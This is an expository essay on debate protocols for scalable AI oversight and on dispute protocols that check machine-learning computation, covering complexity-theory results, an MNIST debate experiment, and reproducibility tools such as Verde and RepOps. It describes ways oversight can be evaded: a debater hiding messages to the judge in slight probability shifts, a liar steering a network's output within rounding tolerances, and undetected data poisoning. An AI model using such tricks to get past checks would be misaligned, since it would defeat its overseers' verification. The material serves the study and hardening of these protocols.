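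The school with 2ⁿ exams shows where the extra power comes from. Alice claims that all the exams fit into three time slots without clashes, but the timetable is too long for anyone to read. In an ordinary debate, Bob names two exams that can't share a slot, and Alice says which slot each is in. Because she sees both names before she answers, she can give different slots for any such pair, even if no valid timetable exists.

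Suppose four of the exams all clash with one another. Three slots can't hold them, but Alice can still assign different slots to any two that Bob names. With cross-examination, Bob asks one copy of Alice about one exam and another copy about the other, and neither copy hears the other's question. If the copies answer consistently, their answers form a single timetable, which must put two of the four exams in the same slot, and Bob asks about those two. If the copies don't answer consistently, he asks several of them about the same exam and shows that they disagree.

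The copies hold Alice to an answer of exponential length, though the judge sees only two of its entries. But Alice must also be able to find a valid timetable if one exists, and if none exists, Bob must be able to find the clash in the one she gives. Barnes and Christiano point out in *Debate update* (2020) that the results for both PSPACE and NEXP assume debaters with unlimited computing power. They think that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, one can trust only conclusions in MA, a class like NP except that the proof check may use randomness.

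### Writing out the whole trace

If a trace is short enough to write down, Alice can publish all of it and Bob can point to one location for the judge to check, much as in Jain and colleagues' game for matrix multiplication. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove (Theorem 5.3) that this protocol works for any computation of T steps. The debaters' time and the number of oracle queries have the same bounds as in bisection, but the judge needs only O(l log T) time, where l is the length of an oracle query.

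In the run of sixteen steps, Alice would write all seventeen values, Bob would say "the step from 10 to 11", and the judge would read two numbers. As before, if the result is false, at least one entry is wrong, and Bob can find it by running the computation himself.

With bisection, the judge's time was O(S log T). The state size S no longer appears in the bound because the trace here contains only the bit that the machine writes at each step, and an ordinary step depends on just a few earlier bits. If the disputed step is an oracle query, the judge also has to read the query, which in the contract review would be the passage that the lawyer is asked about. For a passage of 1,000 bits in a run of 2⁴⁰ steps, the judge needs at most 1,000 addresses of 40 bits each, however much memory the program used.

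*Debate is efficient with your time* applies this to circuits, where the judge reads at most log s + 3 bits for a circuit of s gates. Alice writes the value of every gate. The judge reads Bob's pointer to a gate, which takes log s bits, then the value Alice gave for that gate and the values of its two inputs, which take one bit each. Everyone knows how the gates are wired, so Bob can't mislead the judge about which inputs belong to the gate. If the last gate doesn't have the value Alice is defending, Bob can point to that instead.

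The method can also reduce the judge's own work. Suppose the judge of another debate would have to run a long check on the transcript, and a circuit with 2²⁰ (about a million) gates can perform it. Alice writes out the check gate by gate, Bob points to a gate he thinks is wrong, and the judge reads 23 bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 paper also calls this protocol cross-examination, because it uses the term both for questioning copies of a debater and for letting the judge read selected parts of the transcript. This protocol doesn't involve questioning copies. Copies become useful when the trace is too long to write out, because a fresh copy of Alice can be asked for entry k, and its answer stands in for the entry she would have written.

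A deterministic computation has only one correct trace, so an honest Alice has no choice about what to write. But *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that when steps involve chance and she reports probabilities, she can shift her reports slightly, still win the debate, and use the shifts to tell the judge something unrelated to the question. She can pass on more information this way when the debate has more rounds.

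### What the three methods cost

For a run of 2⁴⁰ steps on a machine with 2³⁰ cells of memory, the methods compare roughly as follows.

| | Hash commitments | Cross-examination | Full written trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Alice sends | 40 roots of 32 bytes each | Short descriptions and answers | 2⁴⁰ bits, about 137 gigabytes |
| What the judge reads | The roots, and about 1 kilobyte for each cell opened | The descriptions and any quoted answers | A 40-bit address and the bits that one step uses |
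| Rounds of bisection | 40 | 40 | None |
| What has to hold | Nobody can find a collision, and states are exact data | Copies can't see the later debate, and Bob can predict their answers | Alice can write the trace but can't alter it later |

The judge can keep Alice from altering a written trace by storing it, or by having her publish a Merkle root of it before Bob replies. The Merkle root saves the judge 137 gigabytes of storage but again requires the assumption that Alice can't feasibly find hash collisions, which seems a minor drawback for an ordinary program. Of the three methods, only cross-examination handles ambiguous language, but its guarantee is the least certain.

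### An experiment with handwritten digits

In 2018, Irving and colleagues tested how much it matters that a liar has to choose a lie in advance. They used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw an image that was hidden from the judge. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing single pixels, four or six in total. They could choose which pixels to show but couldn't lie about them.

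The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. On its own, it was right 48.2% of the time with four random pixels and 59.4% with six. A search program, rather than a trained model, picked each of the debaters' moves by simulating 10,000 continuations, with full access to the judge, to approximate perfect play.

In one version, the liar named a false digit before the first pixel, and the judge decided which of the two named digits fitted better. The program played out all nine possible lies for each image, and the liar won if any of them worked. In the other version, the liar named nothing and won if the judge settled on any wrong digit at all. The liar could thus steer towards an 8 or a 3 depending on which pixels the honest player had shown. The honest player won this often:

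| Pixels | Who moves first | Lie left open | Lie fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest player | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | Average | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | Honest player | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | Average | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Fixing the lie in advance raised the honest player's average by 25.5 percentage points with four pixels and by 14.5 with six. It also made the order of play much less important. With four pixels, moving second raised the honest player's average by 17.4 points when the lie was not fixed, but by only 2.9 when it was. According to Irving and colleagues, this is because a claim made in advance reduces the range of arguments that the other side has to answer.

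The liar in this game commits to one of nine digits, which is far less than a trace, and the pixels are always genuine. The experiment is still good evidence that a debater gains a lot from being able to change its claim, at least when the judge is weak and the debaters can reveal little.

Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with language models. Recent experiments fix the debaters' positions and vary other things. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), one debater has to defend a specific true statement and the other a specific false one. The paper's reason is that models trained to be truthful might otherwise use the looseness of language to drift towards the same position in different words, which is close to Barnes and colleagues' worry. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares full debates with shorter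 debates, a single adviser and a judge who works alone. It does not compare debaters who must stick to a claim with debaters who may change it.

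## What refereed games in complexity theory prove

How much a weak judge can settle depends on who sees which messages. In the simplest kind of debate, Alice and Bob see every message, and the judge reads the whole exchange before giving a verdict. Complexity theorists worked out the power of this game decades before anyone proposed it for AI. In 1981, Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer studied *alternating machines*, imaginary computers in which two opposing players choose what happens at some of the steps. The machine accepts an input if the first player can make it accept whatever the second player does. Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995), in *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes*, credit that work with describing PSPACE as the class of questions that two players can settle in polynomially many moves when both see everything.

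### Why open debate decides exactly PSPACE

One half of this claim is that every question in PSPACE has a debate. Bisection provides one, because the size of a program's memory limits how long it can run before it stops or repeats itself. A program whose state takes up S bits has at most 2^S different states. If a deterministic program returns to an earlier state, it loops forever, so any program that stops must do so within 2^S steps. S rounds of halving then narrow the dispute to a single step. With S = 1,000, the run could take about 10³⁰¹ steps, but the judge reads only about a thousand checkpoints of a thousand bits each.

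Lecture slides from the University of Washington present the same game on a network of points, some joined by arrows. One player claims that a path leads from one point to another. There may be many such paths, but the player needs only one. Alice and Bob can therefore also debate a claim such as "this sliding-block puzzle has a solution", where each position allows several moves and the shortest solution may be exponentially long.

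The other half, that open debate can decide only problems in PSPACE, rests on the search through all possible debates described earlier. The computer explores the tree of debates one line of play at a time, reusing memory as it goes. Alice is winning on her own turn if at least one of her moves leads to a position she wins, and on Bob's turn only if all of his moves do.

### What private messages add

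What a very weak judge can settle depends heavily on which messages the debaters hear. *Probabilistic verifiers for asymmetric debates* (Demirci, Say and Yakaryılmaz, 2018) collects several results for a judge whose memory doesn't grow with the input and who doesn't toss coins. If both debaters hear everything, this judge can settle only what it could settle alone, such as whether the input contains an even number of ones. If Alice can't hear Bob, the judge can settle any question that a machine able to make lucky guesses could answer with memory proportional to n, the length of the input. If Bob chooses which of his messages Alice hears, the judge can settle any question that a computer can answer in 2^O(n) time.

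Alice's deafness to Bob helps because it works as a commitment. In the protocol that Demirci and colleagues add for a judge who tosses coins, Alice recites a whole trace, and Bob marks the symbols where he thinks a step is wrong. She can't adjust the trace in response because she doesn't know what he has marked.

In all of these games the judge only listens. Kol and Raz, in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation* (2014), credit Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz (1988) with introducing a game in which the judge also asks questions. In this *refereed game*, the judge talks to each debater privately, so neither learns what the judge asked the other, and the debaters can't talk to each other. The judge can toss coins in secret to choose its questions.

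According to Kol and Raz, Feige and Kilian's *Making games short* (1997) showed that this judge can settle exactly the questions in PSPACE in one round, with one question to each debater and one answer from each. With polynomially many rounds, the judge can settle exactly those in EXP, the class of questions that a computer can answer in exponential time. EXP contains PSPACE and lies inside NEXP, which debate reaches with cross-examination.

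Refereed games can't decide problems outside EXP because exponential time is enough to work out who wins. When messages are private, a player may have to choose at random, as in rock-paper-scissors, and has to play the same way in all positions that look alike to her, so exploring one line of play at a time no longer works. But a computer can write out the whole game tree, which has exponentially many positions, and calculate the best random strategies in time polynomial in the tree's size. Much less is known about games with a few rounds. The online catalogue entry *Class Description* lists it as an open question whether games with any fixed number of turns still decide exactly PSPACE.

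| Game | Who hears what | What the judge keeps secret | Rounds | What the judge can settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer | Both debaters hear everything | Nothing | Polynomially many | PSPACE |
| Feige and Kilian, short game | Each debater hears only the judge | Coin tosses, and the questions to the other debater | One | PSPACE |
| Feige and Kilian, long game | Each debater hears only the judge | Coin tosses, and the questions to the other debater | Polynomially many | EXP |
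| Kol and Raz | Each debater hears only the judge | Coin tosses, and the questions to the other debater | Any number r | The output of a given circuit, at a cost that falls as r grows |

Kol and Raz study refereed games that settle the output of a circuit with s gates and depth d, where depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from an input to the output. Their game with r rounds needs d^(1/r) bits of messages, multiplied by some power of log s. Ignoring that factor, a circuit of depth 2²⁰ (about a million) needs about a million bits in one round, 1,024 in two rounds and 32 in four. Bisection has the same trade-off, since Alice can save rounds by giving more checkpoints at once.

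Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum's method needs only one untrusted party, but the number of bits and the number of rounds both grow in proportion to d, again multiplied by a power of log s. A second debater therefore saves a great deal of communication on deep circuits if one of the two is honest.

### Why an oracle defeats a single prover

Complexity theorists call an untrusted party who argues for a claim a *prover*. Shamir proved that a polynomial-time judge who tosses coins can settle any question in PSPACE by talking to a single prover. This theorem, known as IP = PSPACE (IP stands for interactive proofs), seems to make Bob unnecessary.

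A small example shows how the judge manages without him. The statement "x and not y", where x and y are binary digits, is true for one of their four settings, x = 1 and y = 0. A prover falsely claims that it is true for two. The judge replaces the statement with the formula x(1 − y), which equals 1 when the statement is true and 0 when it is false, so adding up the formula over all four settings gives the count. All calculations keep only the remainder after dividing by 17.

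1. The judge asks for the sum over y alone, as a formula in x. The true answer is x. The prover's formula has to give values at x = 0 and x = 1 that add up to 2, so she sends 2x.
2. The judge picks a random value for x from 0 to 16, say 5. The prover's formula gives 10, so she now has to defend the claim that 5(1 − y), added up over y = 0 and y = 1, is 10.
3. She sends 10(1 − y) as the formula in y. The judge picks a random value for y, say 3, and her formula gives −20, which leaves a remainder of 14.
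4. The judge puts x = 5 and y = 3 into the original formula and gets −10, which leaves a remainder of 7. Since this isn't 14, the judge rejects the claim.

Two different formulas of this simple kind agree for at most one of the 17 values, so the prover's lie has at most a 1 in 17 chance of surviving each random choice. A larger prime number makes that chance negligible. The n digits have 2ⁿ possible settings, but the protocol takes only n rounds. It also doesn't need someone like Bob, who leads the judge to an error by knowing where it is, because a random number is almost certain to expose one.

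Suppose the statement also says that a lawyer approves the passage whose number has the binary digits x and y. In the last step, the judge would have to ask the lawyer about the passage with digits 5 and 3, which doesn't exist because binary digits are 0 or 1. The lawyer could invent an answer, but the method works only if the invented answers follow a simple formula that also fits the real ones.

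Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate cites proofs by Chang and others and by Fortnow that IP = PSPACE is false when the computation can query a suitable black box. The PCP theorem also fails in that setting. It shows how to rewrite any proof that a computer can check in polynomial time so that a judge has a fair chance of detecting a false claim by reading only three randomly chosen bits. That rewriting, too, needs access to the inner workings of the computation.

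A theorem *relativises* if it stays true when everyone involved can query the same oracle, whatever the oracle is. The equality of open debate and PSPACE relativises. In bisection, the judge applies the step rule once without looking inside it, so a step can be a question to the lawyer. The computer that explores the tree of debates can itself ask the oracle the judge's questions. Chen and colleagues quote UK AISI's alignment team as saying that an interactive proof result must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. The argument is that human judgement is an oracle, because one can ask a person a question but can't write the person down as a formula.

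Feige and Kilian's one-round game doesn't pass this test. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that its proof uses algebra that doesn't relativise, and the catalogue entry *Class Description* states the equality with PSPACE only for computations without an oracle. Kol and Raz build on the same algebra. Private questions have therefore not been proven to save rounds when some steps are human judgements, though the guarantee for the slower open debate still holds.

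### What a single prover can still do

Chen and colleagues, in a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, don't need Bob in two cases. The first is when the computation is *ε-robust*, meaning that its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change.

In their most efficient protocol for this case, the prover lists every oracle query in the run with its answer and sends the Merkle root of the list. She then uses a known cryptographic method to convince the judge that she has a list with this root and that it leads to the claimed result. The judge opens some entries at random and checks their answers with the oracle. If at most a fraction ε of the answers are wrong, the result is still right. If more are wrong, a number of checks proportional to 1/ε will probably find one. For example, when ε is 1%, the probability that 500 random checks all miss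 the wrong answers is below 1%, whether the run has ten thousand oracle queries or a billion.

This works only against a prover who can't break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give a protocol that holds against a prover with unlimited computing power, but it takes more rounds, and the judge needs more oracle queries if later queries depend on earlier answers. The prover must first send checksums of her lists. Without them, several slightly different lists could pass the test, and she could choose among them after hearing the judge's questions, as a debater could with a vague checkpoint.

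They consider robustness a natural assumption for human judgement. People make mistakes, so a result that a few wrong answers could overturn isn't very meaningful. They suggest adding redundancy, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer.

But redundancy of this kind does little for contract review, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues use as an example. Suppose the contract has 10,000 passages, a single bad one makes it unacceptable, and five lawyers vote on each. Changing three votes on one passage can reverse the result. That is 3 votes in 50,000, so ε has to be below 0.006% and 1/ε above about 17,000. The judge would need more lawyers' answers than there are passages. In a debate, Bob names the bad passage and the lawyer reads only that one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose laws and contracts because small details matter in them, and they mention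 misplaced commas that cost companies and governments millions. The single-prover method suits a claim that is true by some margin, such as "at least 90% of these reviews are favourable" when the true figure is 95%.

The second case is a computation whose oracle is a low-degree polynomial. Such an oracle can give a meaningful answer about a passage with the digits 5 and 3, so the algebra works again and the judge needs only one oracle query. Nobody can extend a lawyer's answers to such a polynomial, but Chen and colleagues point out that this can be done for any database, such as a copy of the web. They describe the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

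### How little the judge has to read

People have limited time, so it also matters how much of a debate the judge has to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures this by *debate query complexity*. For a yes-or-no question f about an input of n bits, DQC(f) is the smallest number of bits, counting both input and transcript, that a judge must read in a debate that the honest side can always win. The debate can be any length.

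The main theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues is that the questions with a DQC of at most a fixed multiple of log n are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. The "/poly" means that the computer answering the question also receives a hint of polynomial length, which may depend on the input's length n but not on its contents.

Every question in PSPACE has a debate of polynomial length with a polynomial-time judge. A circuit with nᶜ gates, for some constant c, can compute that judge's verdict. If Alice writes out the gates of that circuit, as in the earlier example with a million gates, the new judge reads only c log n + 3 bits.

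In the other direction, suppose a judge reads a log n bits, choosing each place after seeing the previous bits. Across all possible debates, this judge could look at fewer than nᵃ places, so the players can skip every round that contains none of them. An honest Alice can imagine any message from Bob in a skipped round and carry on, because her strategy works whatever he sends. The remaining debate has polynomial length, and a table of polynomial size can list where the judge looks next after each possible sequence of bits. With that table as the hint, a computer can decide the question in polynomial memory by exploring the tree of debates.

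If a question depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge needs at least about 20 queries, since log₂ of a million is about 20. The paper concludes that about 20 are enough however complex the question is, but if the original judge's work takes n³ gates, the protocol's bound is 63 bits, which is still very little. Randomness would hardly help, because a randomized judge who may be wrong a third of the time still needs at least log n − 3 bits.

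Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) proved that a judge who tosses a number of coins proportional to log n can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE while reading a constant number of bits of the debate. This count can be lower than the DQC bound because it excludes the input, which their judge can read in full. For a person checking a long contract, reading the input often takes the most time, so DQC, which counts input bits, is the more relevant measure.

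The judge's memory and randomness can be limited as well as its reading. *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* (Gezer, 2026) shows that a judge with a fixed amount of memory and a fixed number of coin tosses, however long the input is, can settle any question in P with as small a chance of error as desired. The debate simulates a machine with several heads that read different parts of the input. Alice reports what every head reads at each step. The judge secretly picks one head at random to follow and rejects Alice's claim if she misreports what that head reads. If she lies about another head, Bob can abandon the round so that she can't drag it out forever, and the judge starts again with a new random choice.

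With four heads and an allowed error of 1%, Gezer's formula gives 35 rounds and 70 coin tosses. But this judge reads the whole debate, so the result saves memory and randomness rather than time. That could help a tiny automatic checker but is of little use to a human judge.

### Fallible judges and strategies that nobody has found

These theorems assume that the judge checks the last step correctly. When that step is an oracle query, the oracle's answer is correct by definition. If the lawyer would wrongly approve a passage, an honest debater has to predict the mistake and argue accordingly. The debate then correctly establishes what follows from the lawyer's opinions, even if the contract is unsound.

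A judge who makes mistakes about exact steps causes a different problem. Suppose the judge of the trillion-step simulation gets one step in a million wrong, and always the same ones. Random spot checks would seldom land on these steps, but the run contains about a million of them. A dishonest Bob who knows of one can keep naming the half that contains it until the dispute narrows to that step and the judge wrongly rejects a true claim. Repeating the debate doesn't help, because the judge will make the same mistake again. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) treats such errors as a research problem in its own right.

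The theorems also prove only that a winning strategy exists. AI developers would have to train models to find it, and the verdicts may give the models little to learn from. If Alice's fixed trace of 2⁴⁰ steps contains one error, a Bob who picks halves at random will find it about once in a trillion debates. A model that can already reason would start much closer to the winning strategy, but the theorems don't show that training would get it there. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* therefore lists "exploration guarantees", assurance that training tries enough different strategies, among the things that debate still needs. It also lists good human input and a solution to arguments whose flaw neither debater can find.

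## Disputes over real programs and the need for identical reruns

When Alice and Bob are computers running a program, Bob doesn't need training to find the wrong step, because he can compare Alice's states with those of his own run. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) uses this to let a weak computer check work that it hands to stronger ones. The client sends the same program to several servers. If two of them disagree, the client bisects their traces to find where they diverge, comparing hashes instead of full states, and drops any server that got the disputed step wrong. This requires only one honest server, whereas a majority vote would require most of them to be honest.

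Canetti and colleagues built Quin, a prototype for Windows programs, and tested it on live cloud servers. A state is the contents of the program's memory and the processor's registers, and a step is one machine instruction. Bisecting a run of three billion instructions, roughly a second's work for a modern processor, takes 32 rounds. The 2013 journal version, *Refereed Delegation of Computation*, adds a single-round game that works even against servers with unlimited computing power, but it covers only computations that a very shallow circuit can perform.

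Blockchains use the same game, called *fraud proofs* there. Someone posts the result of a computation done elsewhere, others have a limited time to challenge it, and a program on the blockchain acts as judge. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) traces TrueBit and two later Ethereum systems, Arbitrum and Optimism, back to Canetti and colleagues' protocol. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost of disputes about neural networks on an Ethereum test network. Posting a result took about 226,000 gas, the unit in which Ethereum charges for computing, and a dispute of 11 to 13 rounds took about 2 million. *BitVMX* (2024), a design for Bitcoin, splits the trace into four parts per round, so three rounds single out one of 64 steps.

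### From a training run to one operation

Verde is a protocol for disputes about machine learning. A client gives two servers the same job of training a language model. The client fixes the model's initial weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the training data, and the optimizer (the rule for changing the weights). In one training step, the model makes predictions on a batch of text, the program works out how each weight contributed to the errors, and the optimizer changes the weights accordingly.

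One such training step counts as one step of the trace. The state includes the weights and the optimizer's running averages. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), which checks training by replaying parts of it, also includes the state of the random number generator, the position in the schedule that sets the size of the weight changes, and the position in the data. If any of these is missing, an honest rerun can diverge from the original run even though the saved weights look fine.

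These states are large. Llama-8B has eight billion weights, which take up 32 gigabytes at 32 bits each, and the optimizer's averages take up another 64 gigabytes. Arun and colleagues needed about 15 seconds to hash all of this on a computer with an Apple M3 chip. Doing that after every training step would add a lot of time, so the servers save and hash their states only occasionally, and recompute the states in between if a dispute arises.

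Suppose the training takes 8,000 steps and each server saves a checkpoint every 400 steps, 20 in all. The judge compares the two lists of hashes and finds the first checkpoint where they differ. Both servers rerun the 400 steps before it, recording a hash every 20 steps. The judge again finds the first difference, and the servers rerun the 20 steps before it and hash every state. After three exchanges, the judge has narrowed the dispute to one training step, and each server has repeated 420 steps, or 5.25% of the job.

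Arun and colleagues calculate that the repeated work always stays under 6% with 20 checkpoints per level and under 1.1% with 100. Storing Llama-8B's weights at 20 checkpoints takes a few hundred gigabytes, and storing them at 100 takes a few terabytes. Saving the optimizer's averages as well triples the storage. The protocol divides the stretch into many parts each round instead of halving it, because hashes are so short that sending a hundred at once adds less overhead than extra rounds would.

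One training step of a large model is still too much for the judge to rerun, because the judge would have to download many gigabytes and have a machine that can hold them. The servers therefore narrow the dispute to a single operation within the step. A training step is a fixed list of operations, such as matrix multiplications, whose inputs come from the checkpoint, the data or earlier operations. For each operation, the servers record what it is, where its inputs come from, and hashes of its inputs and outputs. They send the judge the hashes of these records in order, and the first mismatch identifies the disputed operation. The checkpoint hash from the first phase is the Merkle root of the same records, so neither server can change its account of the step between phases.

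Often the judge can now decide without computing anything. If the servers disagree about which operation belongs at this point, the client's specification settles it. If they disagree about an input, the judge asks for proof that it matches the checkpoint or earlier operation it came from, which the servers agree on. The judge has to perform the operation only if the servers agree on everything except its output. In most language models, the largest operation is a matrix multiplication that compares every word in a text with every other. Arun and colleagues point out that one can split it into pieces that each need only dozens of megabytes of memory. They estimate that the judge needs about a hundredth of the computing resources that running the model takes.

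Such a dispute settles only whether the servers followed the specification. If someone has planted harmful text in the agreed training data, a server that trains on it faithfully wins every dispute. Xia and colleagues also say that their audit cannot detect this kind of data poisoning.

### Why two honest machines can disagree

The method depends on honest servers producing exactly the same hashes. Changing a single bit of the state changes the hash completely, so comparing hashes can't distinguish a harmless difference from fraud. Harmless differences are common because computers round after every floating-point addition, so the result of a sum depends on the order of its terms.

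Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 and adds each 0.4 in turn, it rounds 100.4 to 100 both times and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then rounds 100.8 to 101. Real machines keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the last digit.

Neural networks run mostly on GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once. A GPU computes different parts of a long sum in parallel and then combines them. How it divides the sum depends on the chip and the software, so two honest servers with different GPUs can get different results from the same program.

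Suppose Alice cheats at training step 5,000, and Bob is honest but uses a different GPU. Rounding may already make their hashes differ after the first step. The search then ends at that step, and Bob loses if the judge's machine rounds as Alice's does. *EigenAI* (2026) calls such variation, which no ordinary user would notice, "catastrophic" for a system that compares reruns.

Arun and colleagues therefore wrote a library of *reproducible operators*, RepOps, which fixes the order of the additions. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of many products. RepOps lets the GPU compute different entries in parallel, but always adds the products within each entry from first to last. It also has its own versions of functions such as the exponential and the sine.

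Fixing the order leaves part of the GPU idle. Compared with the standard software, which uses Nvidia's own routines, RepOps took this much extra time:

| Model and task | T4 (16 GB) | A100 (40 GB) | A100 (80 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, inference | 74% | 84% | – |
| DistilBERT, training | 258% | 312% | – |
| Llama-1B, inference | 218% | 58% | – |
| Llama-1B, training | 374% | 67% | – |
| Llama-8B, inference | – | – | 98% |
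| Llama-8B, fine-tuning | – | – | 126% |

Inference means running a finished model, and fine-tuning means training it further, here by adjusting only a small set of added weights. DistilBERT, a small language model with 66 million weights, does badly partly because small matrices give the GPU less parallel work. For large matrices alone, the extra time was about 35% on a T4 and 60% to 70% on an RTX 3090, though the paper's introduction gives a figure below 30%.

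If two servers train Llama-1B on 40-gigabyte A100s, they together use about 3.3 times as much computing time as one ordinary run. That is a lot for a routine job, but Arun and colleagues estimate that a cryptographic proof by a single server would take at least 10,000 times as much computation as the original. The comparison somewhat overstates Verde's advantage, because a proof works even if no server is honest, while Verde needs at least one honest server. RepOps also handles only 32-bit arithmetic on one GPU, whereas developers train large models on many GPUs and mostly with fewer bits.

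Other researchers get identical results without fixing the order of operations everywhere. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran language models with unmodified software and found that a rerun usually gives exactly the same bits. The rerun has to use the same type of GPU, software versions and number format, and process the same number of requests together. The contents of the other requests make no difference. The only real randomness Cankaya found came from routines in which parallel parts of the GPU add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Only some models with weights compressed to integers used these routines.

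The judge doesn't need the same GPU, either. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduces exactly how several Nvidia GPUs round, and tested it on parts of the language model Qwen 3 4B and on a full pass through it. The server only has to record one extra number per pass, the number of requests it processed together. The rounding errors are then evidence of which hardware and software the server used.

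By comparison, Cankaya cites a speed loss of about 20% for an earlier set of routines that give the same result however many requests are handled at once, although the AI company DeepSeek reports very little loss with its own routines. *LLM-42* (2026) describes another approach, in which the system generates text quickly, rechecks it using a fixed order of additions, and goes back if the results differ.

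Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 training steps bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. They used a 16-bit number format, which RepOps doesn't support. This was fine-tuning rather than training from scratch, but it suggests that exact reruns are possible with the formats developers use.

### A difference that doubles at every step

Letting the judge accept nearly equal states works badly for chaotic systems, in which tiny differences grow exponentially. A standard example is the logistic map, x → 4x(1 − x), which turns a number between 0 and 1 into another such number.

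Writing x as sin²θ makes the growth easy to follow. The rule turns sin²θ into 4 sin²θ cos²θ, which is (2 sin θ cos θ)², or sin²(2θ). Each step doubles the angle θ, so any difference between two angles doubles too.

Suppose two honest machines start with angles that differ by 2⁻⁵³, about 10⁻¹⁶. Many programs store numbers in a 64-bit format called double precision, where 2⁻⁵³ is the gap between neighbouring numbers just below 1, so ordinary rounding can produce a difference of this size. After t steps, the angles differ by 2ᵗ⁻⁵³, and the values of x differ by at most the sine of that:

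| Steps | Largest possible difference in x |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00000000000000011 |
| 10 | 0.00000000000011 |
| 20 | 0.00000000012 |
| 30 | 0.00000012 |
| 40 | 0.00012 |
| 50 | 0.12 |
| 53 | 0.84 |

The difference in x is multiplied by a factor between 0 and 4 at each step, and on average it roughly doubles. After about 53 steps, the states of the two runs are unrelated, even though both machines ran the program correctly. A judge who compares the states at that point will wrongly conclude that one of them is false, unless the tolerance is so wide that almost any answer passes.

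If both machines use identical arithmetic, they make the same rounding errors, so the dispute has a definite answer again. But the judge learns only what the program outputs. After 1,000 steps in double precision, the judge cannot tell from that number where the exact rule would have led from the same start. Likewise, if the astronomer's planets move chaotically, an identical rerun confirms only what the simulation did with its particular rounding.

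### How a liar can use the tolerance

The judge could instead apply the tolerance to a single step. Bob names a step, the judge repeats it from the state Alice gave, and Alice wins if her next state is close enough. Honest runs on different machines pass this test even when they end far apart, but a dishonest Alice can also pass by keeping the error in each step within the tolerance.

Suppose the logistic map runs for 1,000 steps, and the judge accepts any step that is right to within one millionth. Alice wants to report a result of her choosing. Some angle at most π/2 (about 1.57) away from the true final angle gives that result. A change to the angle at step 979 doubles 21 times by the end, growing by a factor of 2,097,152, so she needs to change it by at most 1.57/2,097,152, or about 0.00000075. This changes x by no more than the same amount, which is within the judge's tolerance, and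 she can follow the rule at every other step.

Every step of her trace now passes, so Bob can't win by naming any of them. If the judge makes the tolerance a thousand times smaller, Alice only has to start ten steps earlier.

How dangerous a tolerance is depends on what the rule does to small differences. If each step multiplies a difference by at most L, and the judge allows an error of ε per step, then the total error after T steps is at most

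ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵀ⁻¹).

If L is 1/2, old errors shrink at each step and the total error stays below 2ε, however long the run. If L is 1, the total can reach Tε, so an allowance of 10⁻¹² per step permits an error of 1 after a trillion steps. If L is 2, the bound is ε(2ᵀ − 1), which soon grows too large to be a useful limit.

Yao and colleagues tested how much a liar could alter a neural network's computation while staying within a tolerance. In TAO, Bob repeatedly names the first part of the network whose output differs from his own by more than a set limit, until one operation is left. The researchers compared several ways of setting this limit. One limit is the largest rounding error the operation could produce, which for a sum of n numbers grows in proportion to n. A tighter one assumes that rounding errors partly cancel, so it grows only with the square root of n. They also set limits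 by measuring how much results differed across four types of GPU and multiplying the differences by three. For language models, these measured limits were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the calculated ones.

They then attacked their own system, using an optimisation method to search for small errors throughout the network that stayed within the limits but together changed its answer. The attacks succeeded this often, depending on how far the chosen answer was from winning at the start:

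| Model | Worst-case limits | Limits assuming cancellation | Measured limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large (language) | 14.6–58.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B (language) | 6.4–12.6% | 0.6–2.4% | 0% |
| ResNet-152 (images) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

No attack beat the measured limits, even when Yao and colleagues made them up to three times looser, and none of 1,000 honest runs triggered a dispute. This is encouraging, but they tested only one method of attack, and a better one might still succeed. Using the measured limits also requires more trust than exact arithmetic, where one honest server was enough. When the calculated limit can't settle the last operation, a committee reruns it and votes, so the result depends on most of its members being honest.

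These attacks also cover only one pass through a network. Within a single pass, Yao and colleagues found that rounding errors didn't build up steadily from one operation to the next. For training or writing long texts, they suggest finding the first bad step and then the bad operation inside it, much as Verde does, but they didn't test this. In a chaotic run like the one above, no single step would look bad. In text generation, a tiny rounding difference can also decide which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and everything after that word may change. Yao and colleagues propose agreeing on a tie-breaking rule in advance.

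The method in *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) allows small differences but leaves the server less freedom. Language models normally choose words partly at random, so a server could blame a strange choice on chance. To prevent this, the server and the checker use the same random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. The checker compares the text with what a trusted copy of the model would have chosen, and the two agree on nearly every word if the server ran the model honestly.

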